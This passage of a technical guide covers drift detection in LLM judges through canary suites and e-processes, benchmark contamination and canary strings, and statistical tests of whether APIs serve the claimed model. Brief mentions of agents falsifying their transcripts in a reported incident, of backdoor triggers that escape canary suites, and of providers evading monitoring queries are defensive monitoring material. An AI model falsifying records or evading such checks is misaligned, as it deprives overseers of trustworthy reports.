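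If the old judge is about to become unavailable, an evaluator who kept past outputs can rescore them with the replacement. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing outputs with the date of scoring so that others can rescore them too. Rescoring only some of the outputs may be enough. In a simulation of the Qwen upgrade, Zhang and Yang measured how closely a selection matched the one from a full rescoring, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Using the old scores alone gave 0.78, while combining them with 80 to 150 new verdicts gave between 0.90 and 0.94.

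Moving to a judge from a different family is usually more disruptive than upgrading within the same family. Across 12 such moves in the same study, 40% to 77% of the top 30% changed. An evaluator who has to switch families and no longer has the old outputs should start a new series of scores and mark the break wherever old and new scores appear together.

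## Canary suites and canary strings

Suppose a chatbot's average score falls during a week in which nobody knowingly changed anything. Either the chatbot's answers have become worse or the judge model has become stricter. A canary suite helps to distinguish the two because its items and their human verdicts stay the same. Apart from random variation, the judge's scores on the suite can change only if the judge, its prompt or the way its provider serves it has changed.

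### Building a suite

The items should resemble those the judge normally grades and vary in difficulty. Easy items, such as a plainly correct answer, show whether the judge still works at all. Borderline items are more sensitive, because a slight change in strictness can turn a pass into a fail. The suite should also include known failures, such as wrong answers that an earlier version of the judge accepted, to show whether an update has fixed an old fault or brought it back.

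Evaluators can't easily predict which items will be borderline. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) uses fictional job applications, loan applications and medical cases to test whether models treat people differently according to their names. Each case was designed as a clear yes, a clear no or borderline. Claude Haiku advanced 50.7% of the borderline job applicants, as intended, but approved 93.8% of the borderline loans. Llama 3.1 8B approved 56.0% of the same loans. An item that is borderline for one model may be easy for another, so evaluators should test candidate items on the judge they plan to use before choosing.

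The human labels need checking too. Morla and colleagues asked one practitioner in each field to review their 48 cases, and the practitioners agreed with 40 of the intended labels. Some disagreements came from faults in the cases. Three job applications could not be labelled because they didn't give the seniority of the post. The clinician rejected three "clear no" labels because triage decides who is seen first and doesn't turn patients away. The researchers had also rewritten two titles that gave away the intended answer. A second person should therefore label every item before the evaluator freezes the suite.

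The canary items should also cover the whole range of scores that the judge uses. In Zhang and Yang's study, the older Gemma judge gave every canary item a score between 6 and 8. This narrow range partly explains why recalibration failed for Gemma, because the line fitted to those items was far too steep.

The evaluator should keep the suite out of the judge's training data and prompt examples. Otherwise the judge may do well on the suite and badly on other items. The suite should also be separate from the calibration set, the labelled sample used to estimate the judge's error rates. If the two shared items, one wrong label would distort both the correction based on those rates and the check on that correction.

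The evaluator can publish a hash of the suite to show later that nobody has replaced an item or altered a label. Morla and colleagues publish a short hash of each of 36 private test cases and another hash covering the whole list, so outsiders can check without seeing the cases that the set has not changed.

### Rescoring fixed items among live traffic

An evaluator who runs the suite once a month may not notice a change for weeks. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, instead mixes the items into live traffic. After every few live items, the harness picks one canary item at random and sends it to the current judge. If y is the judge's score and h the human label, both between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is

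g = (y − h + 1) / 2

The gap is 0.5 when the judge agrees with the human label, higher when the judge is more lenient, and lower when it is stricter. The calculation doesn't use the chatbot's answers, so changes in the chatbot's quality don't affect the gap.

Before monitoring starts, the judge scores the whole suite, and the average gap becomes the baseline, q. The test measures movement away from this baseline, so a q above 0.5 is no reason for an alarm if the judge has always been slightly lenient.

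An ordinary significance test is unsuitable for this because the chance of a false alarm grows as the evaluator repeats the test after every new score. At the usual 5% level, each run on unchanged data has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm. Li instead uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that an evaluator can check at every step without inflating the false alarm rate.

The e-process works like a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the judge has become more lenient. After each canary item, the software multiplies the wealth by

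1 + λ(g − q)

where λ is the size of the bet. The software must choose λ from earlier results, before it sees the new score. A second account bets that the judge has become stricter and uses 1 + λ(q − g).

If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so the bets are fair and neither account tends to grow. If an account starts at 1 and every bet is fair, the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most one in 40, however long the betting continues. This bound, called Ville's inequality, is why the evaluator can check the wealth as often as they like.

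A judge that scores several qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, needs two accounts for each. With R qualities, or rubrics, there are 2R accounts. Li raises an alarm when any account reaches

2R / α

where α is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm over the whole period. Each account then has at most an α/2R chance of a false alarm, and together they have at most α.

### An example with one rubric

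Suppose a judge has one rubric, an α of 0.05 and a baseline of 0.50. The threshold is 2 × 1/0.05 = 40. The provider then updates the judge, making it 0.06 more lenient on the 0-to-1 scale. Rescaling halves this difference, so the gap moves from 0.50 to 0.53.

With a bet size of 1 and no noise, the lenient account grows by 3% with each check. Its wealth is about 4.4 after 50 checks and 19 after 100, and it crosses 40 after 125. If the harness sends one canary item for every five live items, detection takes 625 live items. A shift twice as large would take 64 checks to detect.

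Real scores are noisy, which slows the growth. Suppose each gap falls either 0.2 above or 0.2 below its average of 0.53, with equal probability. A check then multiplies the wealth by 1.23 or 0.83. One gain and one loss multiply it by 1.23 × 0.83, or about 1.02, so the wealth grows by about 1% per check. It now takes roughly 357 checks to reach 40.

Smaller bets can help when scores are noisy. In this example, reducing the bet to 0.73 cuts the wait to about 325 checks. Li's method sets the bet automatically by dividing the average of past deviations from the baseline by the average of their squares. The bet is larger when the deviations are consistently on the same side of the baseline. Scores from before the change pull the average towards zero, so the first bets after a change are usually small.

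### Deciding whether the judge or the system changed

The canary suite runs alongside a main monitor, which tests for a fall in the chatbot's quality. In Li's design, a cheap model scores every live item and the main judge scores a sample of them. Another set of e-processes tests for lower scores in each combination of topic and rubric. If the judge becomes stricter, the main monitor may raise an alarm even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

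A guard window gives the canary suite time to catch up. It is a number of live items, W, and the rule has three outcomes:

- **No change:** neither the main monitor nor the canary suite raises an alarm.
- **The judge changed:** the canary suite raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within W items afterwards.
- **The system changed:** the main monitor raises an alarm and the canary suite doesn't raise one within W items.

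A wider window makes the evaluator less likely to mistake a change in the judge for a change in the system. It doesn't add false alarms about the judge, because the limit of α holds however long the test runs. However, the evaluator must wait for W more items before concluding that the system has changed.

If the judge and the system change together, the rule is to attribute a drop in measured quality to the judge. This is reasonable, because scores from a changed judge are poor evidence that the system got worse. But if the system did get worse, the evaluator won't find out until they have recalibrated the judge and resumed monitoring.

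### How well the method worked

Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items from two public datasets with human ratings. HelpSteer2 contains assistant answers rated on five rubrics, and TL;DR contains summaries rated on four. The suite had 200 items, and the harness sent one for every five live items. Each condition had 60 streams, and any change took place after item 300. In these tests α was 0.1, so the thresholds were 100 and 80.

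| Test | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New judge version detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter judge prompt correctly attributed, W = 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, e-process | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms on unchanged streams, repeated z-tests | 75% | 67% |

The new version was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. On HelpSteer2, its scores were 0.02 to 0.07 higher on four rubrics and slightly lower on the fifth. Detection took a median of 498 live items, or about 100 checks. All 60 streams contained the same version change, so the result shows that the method reliably detects this change, but not how many different updates it would detect. In a separate comparison, the paper gives the detection rate as 97%, probably because two of the 60 alarms came before the change.

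None of these runs led to the system being blamed, partly because the main monitor is designed to detect only falling scores, so a more lenient judge can't trigger it. The stricter prompt is a better test of attribution. It instructed the same model to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when in doubt, and scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of the five HelpSteer2 rubrics.

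The method correctly attributed 91 of the 120 HelpSteer2 runs with the stricter prompt when the guard window was 50 items, and 110 when it was 300. In half of the 120 runs, the system had also become worse, but "judge" still counted as the right answer. In the 60 runs where only the judge had changed, the method was right 57 times. The paper reports 240 out of 240 for TL;DR, but its results table adds up to 120.

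The method was less reliable when only the system had changed. On HelpSteer2 it detected 41 of 60 declines, missed 17 and wrongly attributed two to the judge. On TL;DR it detected 56.

A small canary suite can miss a change in the judge, and the method may then wrongly attribute the change in scores to the system. With a suite of 50 items and one check for every 20 live items, the method detected the new judge version in four of 60 HelpSteer2 streams. In another test, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25. The main monitor reacted before the small suite could detect the change, and the method wrongly identified the system as the cause in 48 of 60 runs. An evaluator who makes the main monitor more sensitive therefore also needs to run canary checks more often.

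The z-tests in the table are ordinary significance tests repeated after every canary score, which Li describes as the industry default. On HelpSteer2 streams where the judge changed, 16 of the z-tests' 60 alarms came before the change. The Page–Hinkley test, an older method of detecting changes, kept false alarms to 8% after calibration on unchanged streams. But it also detected the new judge version in only 8% of HelpSteer2 streams, so its alarms gave almost no information about that change.

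The full arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the main judge score every live item. The canary checks made up 20 percentage points of that.

### Auditing a planned replacement

Before a planned change of judge, an evaluator can run Zhang and Yang's audit, in which the old and new judges score the same canary suite. This takes about 200 calls (for example, 192 to score 48 items twice with each judge). The audit checks first for lost resolution, then for a changed order, and then for a moved origin.

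| Question | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Can the new judge still tell good items from bad? | More than half of its scores are the same, or its average scores for sound and flawed items are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart | Don't use it |
| Does it rank the items differently? | The two judges' rankings agree less than either judge's own rankings do when it scores the items again | Rescore old items or keep the old judge |
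| Has the pass mark moved? | The judges disagree about pass or fail on more than 10% of items | Recalibrate |

Answering the first question requires both warning signs. The new Mistral judge separated sound from flawed proposals by 0.24 standard deviations, which is close to the limit. When Zhang and Yang repeatedly resampled the canary items, this sign alone caught the fault only 51% of the time. The large number of identical scores was much clearer evidence.

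A suite of about 24 items was enough for the judges that worked properly, provided it deliberately included sound and flawed items. When the researchers drew eight items at random, 62% of the draws lacked the sound and flawed items needed for the comparison.

Zhang and Yang set these limits after seeing some of their results, then tested them on two new pairs of commercial judges, using 288 calls for each pair. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the canary suite, and their pass/fail verdicts differed on 12.5% of items. The verdicts of DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro differed on 16.7%. The audit's recommendation for both pairs was to recalibrate.

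These trials used only the limits for the first and third questions. The rankings from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agreed with each other at 0.85, where 1 is perfect, while each judge's repeated rankings agreed at 0.89 and 0.92. Under the second question, the evaluator should have rescored old items instead of just recalibrating. The same warning sign appeared for all three open-weight pairs, including Qwen, which the researchers classify as mainly a moved origin. The second question probably needs a margin for small differences, or it will lead evaluators to rescore after almost every upgrade.

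The canary suite also poorly estimated how far scores would move on other items. It understated the GPT shift, which was 0.73 standard deviations on the wider pool, and overstated the Gemma shift. The evaluator should score a larger sample of ordinary items when a result is close to a limit or when the size of the shift matters.

### What a suite misses

A canary suite reveals changes only on the kinds of items it contains, so it misses a backdoor unless an item includes the trigger. If a judge has changed only in how it grades code, the average for a suite with few coding items will barely change. Li's test combines all topics because separate tests would each have fewer items and would need a higher threshold.

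The e-process can also miss changes that cancel out, as Gemma's partly did. If they cancel completely, the average gap stays at the baseline and no account grows. An evaluator can reduce this risk by testing easy, borderline and flawed items separately, or by comparing rankings from time to time.

An alarm means the judge has changed, possibly for the better. A judge that used to be too strict triggers the same alarm when it moves closer to the human labels. The evaluator has to compare the new gap with 0.5 to see whether agreement has improved.

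Leaks are a more serious problem, because the provider of a hosted judge receives every canary item, often many times. If the items and labels get into the judge's training data, the judge may reproduce the old labels on the suite even after its standards have changed on other items. A provider that recognised the items could also hide a change of model by sending them to the old one.

Judges recognise some published material. Zhang and Yang asked their judges to identify the research proposals by title and checked the answers. Qwen 3.6 correctly identified 29% and Qwen 3.5 identified 12%. The gap between the two versions' scores was also 0.155 standard deviations larger on the recognised proposals. Those proposals were older and had better reviews, so recognition may not be the cause of the larger gap.

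Evaluators can limit the damage by writing new items, keeping some in reserve and replacing part of the suite regularly. They should have the current judge score each new item before they retire an old one, so that the new item has a baseline.

Human labels also go out of date when a company changes its rules, and a judge that correctly follows the new rules will then trigger an alarm. Li recommends relabelling the suite periodically and calculating a new baseline. For a suite of 200 items with five rubrics, this requires 1,000 human ratings each time. Some tests can detect a changed model without human labels, but they can't show whether its verdicts are right.

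### How canary strings work

A canary string is a marker, usually a long random identifier, placed in test files so that developers can keep them out of training data. The best-known example comes from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks published in 2022. Its task files contain an identifier and a request not to train on the data. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 good practices for benchmarks, including the use of a unique identifier or encrypted test items.

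A developer who wants to respect the notice searches the training data for the identifier and removes every document that contains it. Searching for an exact match is fast enough for very large collections of text, but it misses the identifier if a website has removed the hyphens or a scanning error has changed one digit.

Fuzzy matching allows for such differences. The software can ignore capitalization, spaces and hyphens, then accept any string that differs from the identifier in at most two places. This creates almost no false matches, because an identifier with 32 hexadecimal digits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and only about 112,000 of them are that close to a given one.

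Neither method works when the identifier is missing. Someone may copy a question into a forum post without the notice at the top of the file. Software that prepares training data may remove the notice as clutter, or split a long file so that only the first part contains it. Developers therefore also search for the test questions themselves, usually by looking for runs of words that appear in both the test and the training data.

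Rewording a question can defeat that search too. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test items, and its performance rose to the level of GPT-4. Filters that look for shared runs of words can miss such items.

### What it means if a model reproduces the string

Evaluators can also use the string to check for a leak after training by giving a model the first half of the identifier and asking it to continue. The chance of guessing the remaining 16 digits is less than one in a billion billion, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the model was exposed to the string. Evaluators must first make sure that the model can't search the web and that its instructions don't contain the full string.

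This doesn't prove that the model trained on the test questions. Research papers, software repositories and online discussions may contain the identifier without the questions. Even if the model saw a test file, the string doesn't show how many items it saw, whether they included the answers, or how much they raised its score.

Morla and colleagues try to make the evidence more specific by adding their string only to the private test cases and using the public cases as a control to measure false positives. They argue that if a model reproduces the string and its developers had no access to the private cases, that would indicate a leak. But they also print the string in their paper and in a public repository, so a model could learn it from either. Keeping the string secret and publishing only its hash would provide better evidence.

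A model's failure to reproduce the string is much weaker evidence that the questions were absent from its training data. The developer may have removed the string but left the questions, or the model may have learned from the questions without memorising the string. A developer can also train a model not to repeat the string.

A more sensitive test uses the probabilities the model assigns to text. The evaluator creates, say, 999 false identifiers in the same format and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the real one than to any of them. If the model wasn't trained on the real identifier, it has only a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. This test can't be run on hosted models that don't reveal their probabilities. Reuel and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include a task to detect training on test items.

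### Why strings depend on developers

A canary string keeps a benchmark out of training data only if developers search for the string and remove the files that contain it. A dishonest developer can delete the string and keep the questions, or search for the string to find test files more easily.

Honest developers can also contaminate their training data. OpenAI disclosed in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally entered the model's training data. It found this in a contamination check and left BIG-bench out of its reported results.

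Encryption relies less on developers' attention. If a benchmark's authors publish the questions as an encrypted file, web crawlers collect only unreadable text. The authors can publish the password beside the file, because the aim is to prevent accidental copying. Anyone who decrypts the questions can still train on them or post them elsewhere.

The answers can also reach a model without any test file entering its training data. Angulo and colleagues list five routes and argue that keeping a test set private blocks only the first. A canary string can also help with that route, but only while it stays attached to the questions.

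| What reaches the model | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The test item | A copied, translated or reworded question in the training data | Keeping the test private and filtering training data |
| The item's source | A published medical case on which a private question is based | Checking sources and writing questions that combine several |
| The outcome | The result of an event that the model is supposed to predict | Asking about events after the model's training data ends |
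| The pattern | Many similar problems that teach a shortcut | Changing names and numbers, then comparing scores |
| An answer found during the test | A corrected program in the test machine's files | Removing answers, restricting internet access and reading transcripts |

Angulo and colleagues audited 41 documents, including evaluation papers and material from seven organisations, and found none that addressed all five routes. The audit is a rough guide to what developers disclose, because the two assessors often disagreed. Their median agreement was 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

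Benchmark developers can't rule out the last route for every user. The same coding test may be sound if the agent can't see later versions of the software, but useless if it can look up the repair. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to publish a record of the precautions with each score, and to write "unknown" where they didn't check. The record has a separate entry for monitoring the boundary around the test machine, because the agents in the July 2026 incident falsified some of their transcripts.

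## Testing whether an API still serves the same model

An evaluator without human labels for a canary suite can still test the model itself by comparing its output with output from a known copy or an earlier date. This works for both the evaluated system and a judge model.

Many companies that host models save money by quantising them, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. A dishonest company can also answer some requests with a cheaper model while charging for the original. Other changes are accidental. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone identified them, and at the worst point they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In all of these cases, the user sees only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens.

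An evaluator may want to know whether an API serves the model it names, or whether it serves the same model as last month. To verify the name, the evaluator must compare the API with a genuine copy, either downloaded weights or, for a proprietary model, the developer's own API. Testing for change requires only saved responses, but it cannot detect that a company has served the wrong model from the start. An evaluator who gets a proprietary judge directly from its developer can test only for change, because no independent copy exists.

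### Comparing two samples of output

Because language models choose words partly at random, a tester has to compare many responses. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed this procedure:

1. Choose about 25 prompts. Theirs asked the model to continue short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages.
2. Collect about ten responses to each prompt from the API and ten from the reference weights, with up to 50 tokens in each.
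3. Take every pair of responses to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
4. Average these counts within each sample and between the samples, then calculate

distance = (average within API sample) + (average within reference sample) − 2 × (average between samples)

5. Shuffle the responses between the two samples many times and recalculate the distance. If the real distance is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the models differ.

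Suppose two outputs from the API sample match at 14 positions on average, two from the reference sample match at 12, and one from each sample match at 10. The distance between the samples is then 14 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 6. If the same model had produced both samples, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference. With ten responses per prompt, this test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. It detected 8-bit quantisation well but often missed the smaller step from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It had more than a 50% chance of detecting a model that Gao and colleagues had fine-tuned with a single pass over 1,000 examples. It detected every swap to a model from another family and about three-quarters of swaps between similar Llama models.

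### Ranking one response among many

An API provider can easily notice the same prompt being sent ten times. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the API only once and generate the repeated responses on their own machine. They use 100 prompts from real chatbot conversations and generate 100 responses to each from the reference weights.

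To score each response, the tester uses the reference model to rank all possible next tokens at each position, from most to least probable, then averages the logarithms of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear. A response made of predictable words scores low. The tester then finds where the API's response falls among the 100 local ones, as a fraction between 0 and 1. If the models are the same, these fractions should be spread evenly over that range. If they bunch together, for example near 1 because the API's responses contain more tokens that are improbable under the reference model, the models differ. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures how far the fractions are from an even spread.

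Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to a substitute from none to all, and averaged their test's power over that range. For 4-bit versions of three small models, the average power was 0.39 to 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for Gao and colleagues' test with the same number of API calls. For 8-bit versions of two of the models, it was about 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate, and Gao and colleagues' test did little better. Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules were much easier to detect, with average power of 0.86 to 0.90.

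### Harmless differences

The null hypothesis in both tests is that the API's responses have exactly the same distribution as the reference model's. This is too strict, because an honest company can fail the tests. Its servers may run on different hardware and process each request in a batch with other people's, which slightly changes the token probabilities. It also chooses the decoding settings that control how the software picks a token from those probabilities, such as the temperature (how random the choice is), cut-offs that exclude unlikely tokens, and penalties for repetition. With enough samples, a sensitive test will detect a difference in any of these.

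A missing space can distort a test's results. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service, the sample-comparison test reported a difference every time because the service had dropped the space at the start of each response. This shifted every character by one place and ruined the position-by-position comparison. After they restored the space, the test reported a difference only 21% of the time. The missing space did not cause this error in the ranking test.

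A better null hypothesis is that the API serves the named model in one of several acceptable configurations. Statisticians call this a composite null, and the tester raises an alarm only if the responses fit none of those configurations. For example, Gao and colleagues accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights when they tested commercial APIs. Each added configuration prevents some false alarms but makes it easier for a dishonest company to change the model undetected.

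Whether a difference is acceptable depends on the purpose of the test. A default system prompt may be a legitimate part of a company's service, but an evaluator who compares scores over time needs to know about it if it changes how a judge scores.

### Finding a few substituted responses

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built a test around a long list of acceptable configurations. They reasoned that a decoding setting shifts all the responses a little, whereas occasional substitution leaves most responses alone and adds a few that look very unlike the claimed model's. The test has five steps:

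1. Send 200 different prompts to the API and collect one response to each.
2. Run the claimed model locally on each response and measure the surprise of every token, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. Then calculate

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

where the expected surprise and standard deviation are those for text that the model itself had sampled.

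3. Find the single temperature that brings the sum of the 200 z values closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that affects the whole batch.
4. Count the responses whose z is still above 3.
5. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold. To set it, generate text locally under 16 to 19 acceptable configurations, find the count that each exceeds in only 5% of simulated tests, and take the largest.

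The threshold was 7 for short responses from Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, so at least eight of the 200 responses have to stand out. If a company sends 10% of requests to another model, about 20 responses come from the substitute. At 5%, only about ten do, so nearly all of them would have to stand out unless some responses from Qwen3.8-27B did too.

Mei and colleagues tested this on 26 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) that they considered honest. The false-alarm rate was 6.9% on the worst endpoint and much lower on most, below their limit of 10%. They judged whether endpoints were honest from the companies' documentation and a short check of the temperature setting. If a company was secretly serving a very similar model instead, its passes would have counted in the test's favour.

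Statistical power was measured by mixing real responses from substitute models with responses from the claimed model run locally. With 10% substitution and 200 requests, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings, with a median of 0.99. Each test cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

The other three settings all used the previous release of the same Qwen model as the substitute. On short responses, power was 0.33 or 0.42, depending on which company supplied the old release, and doubling the number of requests raised it to 0.62 and 0.71. On long responses from the developer's own platform, power never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them substituted. This is a serious gap for detecting updates, because consecutive releases are the models a company is most likely to confuse or swap.

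The results depended heavily on which configurations counted as acceptable. When Mei and colleagues left repetition and presence penalties off the list, the false-alarm rate on the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9% for short responses. With the full list, adapted versions of the two older tests had no power to detect 10% substitution. This shows how much power an older test can lose when the list is broad. It doesn't show that the tests are useless, because their inventors had not designed them for such a broad null hypothesis.

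### Detecting change from past responses

Tests for change don't need a copy of the model, and they can be much cheaper than tests that do. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the prompt "x" and request one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat this ten times and compare the results with ten from an earlier date. The test statistic is the absolute change in each token's mean log probability, averaged over the tokens.

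Suppose the API returns two tokens. Their mean log probabilities were −0.4 and −1.6 last month and are −0.5 and −1.4 now. The absolute changes are 0.1 and 0.2, so the statistic is their mean, 0.15. Log probabilities vary between identical requests, so the tester shuffles the old and new results to see how often chance alone would produce a change at least this large.

One token is enough because fine-tuning and quantisation usually change weights throughout a model, which affects its response even to an unrelated prompt. Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small models. They scored each detection method by the probability that its test statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. Log probabilities scored 0.915 overall, compared with 0.878 for a multiple-choice algebra test and 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test.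 The log-probability method could reliably detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. All three methods were worse at detecting LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and changes the model far less. Hourly log-probability checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for sample comparison.

However, Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) obtained almost the same sensitivity from text alone by using prompts they call border inputs, for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input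 tiny numerical variations make it alternate between the two. A slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model stops producing one of them.

The tester finds border inputs by sending many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues use five such prompts, with 50 reference responses to each. Each later check takes three new responses per prompt, 15 in total, and measures how far the mix of tokens has moved from the reference responses. If two tokens are equally likely, three responses will all match a quarter of the time, so a single prompt is weak evidence. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about one in 1,000.

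This test scored 0.87 on a single step of fine-tuning and 0.90 across all kinds of change. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year, compared with $67 a year for the best earlier text-only method, which scored 0.88.

| Test | Access needed | API requests per check | Reported cost | Smallest change detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample comparison | Text; reference weights or past responses | About 250 | Under $1 per check | 8-bit quantisation |
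| Rank uniformity | Text and reference weights | 100, plus 10,000 local responses | Not reported | 4-bit quantisation |
| API-TAIL | Text and reference weights | 200 | Under $0.16 per check, plus computing time | 10% substitution, but not always by a previous release |
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities and past responses | 10 | $0.14 a year, hourly | One step of fine-tuning |
| Border inputs | Text and past responses | 15 | $2.20 a year, hourly | One step of fine-tuning |

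Repeating a test at the usual 5% level produces too many false alarms, as it does with canary checks. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored commercial APIs using log probabilities, they counted a change only if the statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms.

### What tests of commercial APIs found

Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints in summer 2024, run by nine companies and serving four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Microsoft's Azure and Together AI endpoints passed every test. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, but the paper states that the company did not see the results before publication.

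Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to monitor 189 endpoints for over four months, though not all for the whole period, and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Thirty-four of these were in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay fixed. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. The researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the count remains unconfirmed.

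The border-input test found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days, a much higher rate. Chauvin and colleagues had chosen cheap endpoints, which may be less stable, and used a different threshold. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter one.

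Unofficial resellers appear to be much less reliable. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, which resell access to proprietary models without disclosing where they send requests. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested three of them. They mainly used LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Of 24 endpoints, 11 matched a model other than the one advertised, and three more matched the advertised model, but unusually loosely.

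Some of the mismatches look like cost-cutting. Two services' GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But one service's GPT-5-mini matched the full GPT-5, and another's GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o. A reseller has little reason to supply a better model than the customer paid for, so at least some of the 11 mismatches may be errors by the tool. In a trial with known models, which covered only three kinds of substitution, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Zhang and colleagues also ran Gao and colleagues' test on the same 24 endpoints. It rejected 11 on competition maths problems and 16 on science questions, so the result depends heavily on the prompts.

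For proprietary models, a tester can compare a reseller's API with the official one. *KBF* (2026) does this by identifying a model from what it does and doesn't know. In its trials, the test caught all 155 substitutions and flagged none of the 16 comparisons without a substitution, although 16 are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also uses text alone and estimates what fraction of requests a gateway has sent to other models.

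### Companies that hide a substitution

Like canary items, test queries are useless if a dishonest company recognises them and answers them with the genuine model. The company can also answer some queries, chosen at random, with a cheaper model, so that any sample contains mostly genuine responses. Repeated or unusual prompts are the easiest to recognise, so the cheap tests for change are the easiest to evade. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a company could give monitoring queries consistent answers or refuse very short requests. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began to require at least 16 tokens of output through OpenRouter, though not through OpenAI's own API. Nobody has shown that this was meant to prevent monitoring.

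The rank test and API-TAIL both use ordinary prompts and send each one only once, so a company has little by which to recognise a test. API-TAIL also works better against mixing, because it detects a few odd responses rather than a shift in the average. Neither has been tested against a company that knows how it works. Zhu and colleagues name this as a limitation of their test, and Mei and colleagues simulated only companies that choose at random which requests to send to the substitute model. A company could save money by using the substitute only where the two models write similar text, which would leave less difference for either test to detect.

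*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a model continuing another model's text can take on that model's fingerprint, which makes a switch partway through a long conversation harder to detect. To be certain even against a determined opponent, an evaluator needs proof from the company's hardware, which requires the company's cooperation.

### A changed model can still be a good judge

An alarm from any of these tests means that the output has changed measurably. One change that Chauvin and colleagues detected through log probabilities affected only the text of the returned tokens, not their probabilities, and the likely cause was a superficial edit to the software that converts tokens to text. Even a different model may perform a particular task about as well. The shadow API endpoint that advertised GPT-4o-mini most resembled Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues found that the real versions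 of these models scored 44.6% and 42.9% on a set of science questions, but 14.4% and 3.3% on competition maths.

The size of a detected difference is only a rough guide to its effect. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences on programming problems. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart by this measure but about equally inaccurate, because they gave different wrong answers.

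Passing a fingerprint test can mislead in the same way. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there and 83.8% through Google's API. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A fingerprint that ignores small changes can help identify a model, but it can't show that the model is working properly.

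None of these experiments measured whether a judge's verdicts had become more or less accurate. An evaluator has to rescore items with known correct verdicts to find that out. For example, a harness could send one-token checks every hour and rescore the whole canary suite after an alarm. If the judge's agreement with the human labels has not changed, the evaluator can record the date of the alarm and continue. The suite should still run on its own schedule, because a company could recognise the one-token checks and a small LoRA update might not trigger them.

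## Reproducible builds and repeatable inference

An evaluator who has a program's files, not just API access, can use a stricter check than comparing outputs. An independent party can rebuild the files from their declared sources and see whether the result is bit-for-bit identical.

This check is useful because publishing source code doesn't show that the distributed program matches it. Most people download a finished program and never compare it with its source. In both LiteLLM compromises, for example, the published package contained malicious code that was not in the project's public source.

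### Thompson's compiler

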